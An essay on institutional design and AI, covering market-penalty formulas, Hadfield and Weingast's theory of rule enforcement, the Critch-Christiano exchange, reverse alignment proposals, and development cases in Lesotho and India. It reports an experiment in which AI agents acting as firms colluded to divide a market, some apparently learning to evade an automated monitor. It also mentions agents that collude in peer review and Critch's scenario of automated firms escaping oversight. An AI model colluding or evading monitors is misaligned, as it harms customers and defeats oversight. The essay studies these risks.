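Here Δπ is the gain from dividing the market for one round, p is the chance of a penalty and S is its size. If p is one half, the penalty has to be at least 711. But the formula includes only one round's gain, so the penalty it gives is too low when detection is slow. If the firms can divide the market for five rounds before anyone notices, the penalty has to be five times as large.

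The experiment compared three sets of rules and ran each 90 times, using three commercial models in different pairings. Under the first, firms faced no restrictions. Under the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion. Under the third, an automated authority used one program to search public market data for signs of collusion and another to impose penalties from a published list. Penalties could rise from a warning to a fine and then to suspension, and firms had ways to return to good standing. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded collusion in each run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

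The automated authority reduced the average grade from 3.1 to 1.8 and the share of runs with severe collusion from 50 percent to 5.6 percent. The written ban made no reliable difference, as Hindriks and Guala would expect of a rule that nobody enforces.

A grade of 1.8 is still close to moderate collusion. The grades depend on how far firms specialise and how much one firm dominates each product. The authority looked for much the same patterns, so some firms may have learned to avoid the signs of collusion while keeping some of its benefits. Lower prices for customers would be stronger evidence than the grades. The firms also could not lobby the authority or move to another market, so the experiment supports the design view only where an institution already has a strong and honest enforcer.

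Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, applies the design approach to science. AI agents can write papers much faster than anyone can review them, so he proposes that operators earn credits when their agents review papers and spend those credits on submissions. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, because several copies of one model may all miss the same error. Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents, partly to test such rules. He expects problems such as careless reviews written to earn credits and groups of agents that approve each other's work. He also warns that rules that work for people may fail with agents, because an operator can copy or replace an agent that has lost its reputation.

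### Cooperation and its dangers

If the obstacle is coordination, people may already know which rules they want but lack a way to adopt them together. Dafoe and colleagues divide cooperation into four parts: understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. In their traffic example, a driver who wants to cross several busy lanes has to make her intention clear, and another driver may let her in only if she can commit to moving on instead of staying in his lane. A well-designed congestion charge could help them both. Countries preparing for a pandemic have similar problems with much higher stakes. They have to report outbreaks honestly and share the cost of vaccine research, and in a crisis each will be under great pressure to keep medical supplies it promised to others.

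Dafoe and colleagues wanted to build these abilities into machines and to make tools that help people cooperate. They warned that a group can use the same abilities to exclude or coerce outsiders. The simulated market illustrates this risk, because its firms cooperated very well with each other.

Researchers have since paid more attention to such dangers. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) treat collusion as a type of failure alongside conflict and miscoordination. They also list seven conditions that can lead to these failures, including unequal information and commitment problems. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* considers how to adapt methods governments use against cartels, such as fines and leniency for members who confess. One difficulty is working out which agent was responsible.

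Some of this work now resembles the study of institutions. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that safety researchers should evaluate a society of agents as a governed system, because free-riding and overuse of shared resources can appear even when each agent seems well behaved. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) received funding from the US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation. But most of these papers are about machines, and it is unclear how much they will help human institutions such as parliaments and fisheries.

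Hadfield's theory began with human societies. In 2012 she and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that ordinary people do much of the enforcing of rules, by criticising offenders, avoiding them or refusing to trade with them. People who punish in this way lose something themselves, and they achieve little if nobody else joins in, so they need to know what others will treat as an offence. A court or a council of elders can tell them by publicly classifying conduct as acceptable or not. It needs no police of its own if people expect each other to act on its rulings.

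People will rely on such a body only if its rulings are clear, stable and impartial. Hadfield and Weingast derive these qualities from the need to coordinate punishment, whereas lawyers usually defend them as part of justice. Their theory may help explain why allowing punishment did so little good in cities where players punished generous contributors, since punishment is not much use unless people agree on who deserves it. It also applies to powerful states, because a court order has no effect if police officers and officials all expect one another to ignore it. It would count against the theory if people punished the same conduct just as consistently without any shared source of rulings or customs.

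Hadfield now works on AI agents that could take part in such a system. They would notice which conduct others disapprove of and adjust their own. She thinks a fixed list of values would not be enough, because a society's rules change whenever a legislature passes a law or a court decides a new kind of case.

### New tools or better institutions?

A 2021 exchange raised the question of whether technical research on cooperation is worth more than improving existing human institutions. It followed *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In the essay's main story, companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, governments lose track of what the companies are doing, and the companies eventually use up resources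 that people need to survive.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that keep up. The ending is the same each time because competition drives the process, whichever company takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will keep going if one member wanders off. Making one company's software safe would therefore not be enough. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that it directs attention to the structure of a market, including its monopolies, regulators and whether it has unions.

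The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the world would be better if people could reach mutually beneficial deals more often. But he expected coordination among reasonably well-aligned AI systems to be very similar to coordination among people, so he thought it was generally more valuable to improve coordination among existing people and institutions, or to study their problems in detail, than to work on the theory of group decisions or on training several AI agents together.

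Critch accepted part of this but replied that Christiano might be underestimating how much technical work could do for existing institutions. His example was blockchains, shared digital records that let people make "smart contracts", which are agreements that software carries out automatically. He added that he was not claiming blockchains would save the world.

They also disagreed about the story, and did not resolve the disagreement. Christiano thought the disaster would basically not happen if each AI system reliably did what its owner wanted. Critch expected companies to use a system as soon as it was reliable enough to give them an advantage, which is a lower standard than being safe for everyone.

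Critch's example illustrates a limit of technical tools. A smart contract can hold a deposit and pay it out when certain conditions are met. But it would not help the citizens who wanted to compensate their rulers for a reform, because they would have too little to deposit until the reform had made them richer.

The medical match partly supports both men. Roth's redesign needed the kind of detailed study of an existing institution that Christiano recommended, but it also needed a theory that Gale and Shapley had developed to solve an abstract puzzle about college admissions and marriage.

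### Holding the powerful to their promises

Researchers who study commitment problems look for ways to make a promise of compensation believable. Acemoglu's model and the experiment by Galiani and colleagues are examples of this research, as are histories of courts and constitutions. Reverse alignment did not begin with this question, but one of its twelve "grand challenges" is directly relevant to it.

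In that challenge, Weyl and colleagues point out that the effort required to govern has helped protect people from governments. Building a legal case takes work, and officials can investigate only so many people at once, which discourages them from bringing weak or vindictive cases. With AI, surveillance, investigation and enforcement could take much less work. The executive would gain most because it already runs the agencies that do this work, while large numbers of plausible legal filings could overwhelm the courts.

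Weyl and colleagues want permanent records of government decisions that involve AI, and free legal software to help citizens contest those decisions. Courts would use AI to sort cases under human supervision. Legislatures would rebuild their own expertise. The US Congress lost some of its own when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

Such checks would make it harder for a government to break its word without anyone noticing or objecting, but the government would often have to approve and pay for them. Weyl and colleagues think the usual obstacle is a lack of patient funding and of arrangements that let different groups contribute, rather than a lack of good ideas. That is closer to a coordination diagnosis, and it does not explain how to deal with an executive that prefers weak courts.

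Their proposal for paying the people whose writing and art AI companies use has the same gap. Weyl and colleagues argue that the companies already have the information needed to work out what each piece is worth, which critics often say is impossible. Developers' choices about how much to take from each source show how they value the sources relative to one another, and their measurements of how models improve with more data indicate what the whole collection is worth. Organisations like those that collect royalties for musicians could distribute the money.

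RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment* recounts an August 2026 event where the publisher Tim O'Reilly made a similar argument. He pointed to Content ID, the YouTube system that finds copyrighted material in videos and lets the copyright owners earn money from it, as proof that a payment system is possible once somebody builds one. But YouTube introduced Content ID in 2007, the same year that the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion, so engineering was probably not the only factor. Even with a way to calculate payments, AI companies would still need a reason to make them.

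A minority at the event wanted to organise people without relying on advanced computing, for example by forming groups in school districts to campaign for fairer electoral boundaries. This is the more direct response to a power problem, because an organised group can impose consequences on those who refuse a reform. The coalition behind reverse alignment, which had 27 members according to RadicalxChange, was still looking for pilot projects.

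### Living with different values

If people rank ends differently, researchers should look for institutions that people can share without first agreeing on that ranking. Full-Stack Alignment tries to describe people's values more fully. Another of the grand challenges, "communal sensemaking", is about what people know of each other's views. Weyl and colleagues complain that social media platforms choose posts for each user but hide who else sees and approves of them, so people can badly misjudge what others think. They propose labelling posts with the communities that find them unifying or divisive. They also propose that groups such as congregations and unions pay platforms for helping members understand one another, so that platforms depend less on advertisers who pay for attention.

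Agreement alone would be a poor measure of success, since people can agree on a vague statement. Researchers could instead ask people on the losing side of a decision whether the procedure was fair, and check later whether they still obey the result and use the institution. The proposed business model could also have an unwelcome effect, because a congregation that pays for unity may prefer a platform that keeps its members away from sympathetic accounts of other views.

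### When the diagnosis is wrong

The anthropologist James Ferguson wrote the best-known study of politics treated as a technical problem. *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990) is about a development project that the World Bank and the Canadian government supported between 1975 and 1984 in Thaba-Tseka, a mountain district of Lesotho. Many households there lived mainly on wages that men earned in South African mines, and Lesotho had lost much of its best farmland to white settlers in the nineteenth century. But the project's planners thought of the local people as farmers cut off from the modern economy, who needed roads, better livestock and advice.

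The planners wanted villagers to keep fewer, better cattle and sell more of them. But many miners kept herds as savings for old age, and local custom discouraged families from selling the animals for everyday cash. When the project fenced off grazing land for people who joined its scheme, villagers cut the fences.

The project largely failed as a farming scheme, but its road and new offices extended the reach of a government that had seized power after losing an election in 1970. Ferguson argued that planners left out wages, land and party politics because a development agency had no remedy for them. Better research on cattle breeding would not have corrected that omission.

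The opposite mistake is to wait for political change when better administration would help. In 1985 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi of India said that only about 15 percent of the money spent on the poor reached them. Many people blamed such losses on politics, because officials profited from theft and politicians had little reason to stop it. On that view, a better payment system would make little difference.

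The state of Andhra Pradesh later tried one. It gave people who earned wages on public works a card linked to their fingerprints, and local agents working with banks paid them in their villages. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar arranged with the state to introduce the cards in a random order across 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people. In 2016 they reported that in the subdistricts that received the cards early, workers were paid sooner and the share of money lost to theft and similar leakage was about two fifths lower, even though only about half of the payments there used the new system.

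The cards did not end the theft, and leaders still had to be willing to introduce them. The same kind of technology also does not work everywhere. In Jharkhand, another Indian state, the three economists found that fingerprint checks for subsidised food did not reduce theft by themselves and made it harder for some people to collect their rations. Weyl and colleagues also report that failures of India's national identity system have denied food, pensions and welfare to some of the people who most needed them. Even so, if officials in Andhra Pradesh had put off the cards until politics was cleaner, workers would have been left with a loss that the state already knew how to reduce.

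### Studies that could tell the diagnoses apart

Real institutions usually differ in their members, money and history as well as their rules, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Törnberg suggests that researchers could avoid this problem by giving matching groups of AI agents the same tasks under different rules, then attributing differences in the results to the rules. He would measure what a group achieves separately from whether it keeps to its assigned purpose, because a rule can improve one and damage the other. He also points out that such experiments cannot determine whether the purpose is legitimate.

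The same method could turn the removal test into an experiment. The table gives illustrative gains from supplying the missing knowledge, the missing court or both to the two towns that did not know whose discharge was killing the fish.

| What the towns know | No court to enforce a pact | A court that can enforce a pact |
|---|---|---|
| They do not know the cause | 0 | 0 |
| They know the cause | 0 | 10 |

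Researchers who supplied knowledge would find no benefit in a place without a court and a benefit of 10 in a place that already had one. Averaging the two results would give 5 for knowledge, and the same calculation would give 5 for the court, which hides that neither helps by itself. Researchers therefore have to test all four combinations of knowledge and court, or eight if they also vary whether the towns rank ends the same way. They would need to repeat the experiment with people, who may respond differently from AI agents. The game that Galiani and colleagues used would be a good start, since it already varies whether promises are binding.

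To test whether officials pass up reforms out of ignorance or to protect their power, researchers could extend the experiment with Brazilian mayors. They could inform a random selection of mayors about two reforms of similar value and cost, one that leaves their power intact and another that reduces it, such as competitive exams for jobs that mayors now give to supporters. If information increased the adoption of both reforms equally, that would count against the conflict view. If the mayors adopted only the reform that left their power intact, researchers could offer some of them a binding guarantee of compensation, such as extra money for their municipality, and see whether they then adopted the other.

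Separating values from interests is harder. In the town that has to choose between a wild valley, cabins and a ski resort, some residents may want the resort because they need work, and others because they think land should be useful. Researchers could ask all the residents to rank the same options for a distant town where they have nothing to gain or lose. If their rankings became much more alike, the dispute at home was probably about who would benefit. If the walkers still chose the wild valley and the job seekers still chose the resort, values would be the more likely explanation. But people often come to value what they make a living from, and someone whose family has worked at ski resorts for three generations may sincerely believe that every mountain town should have one.
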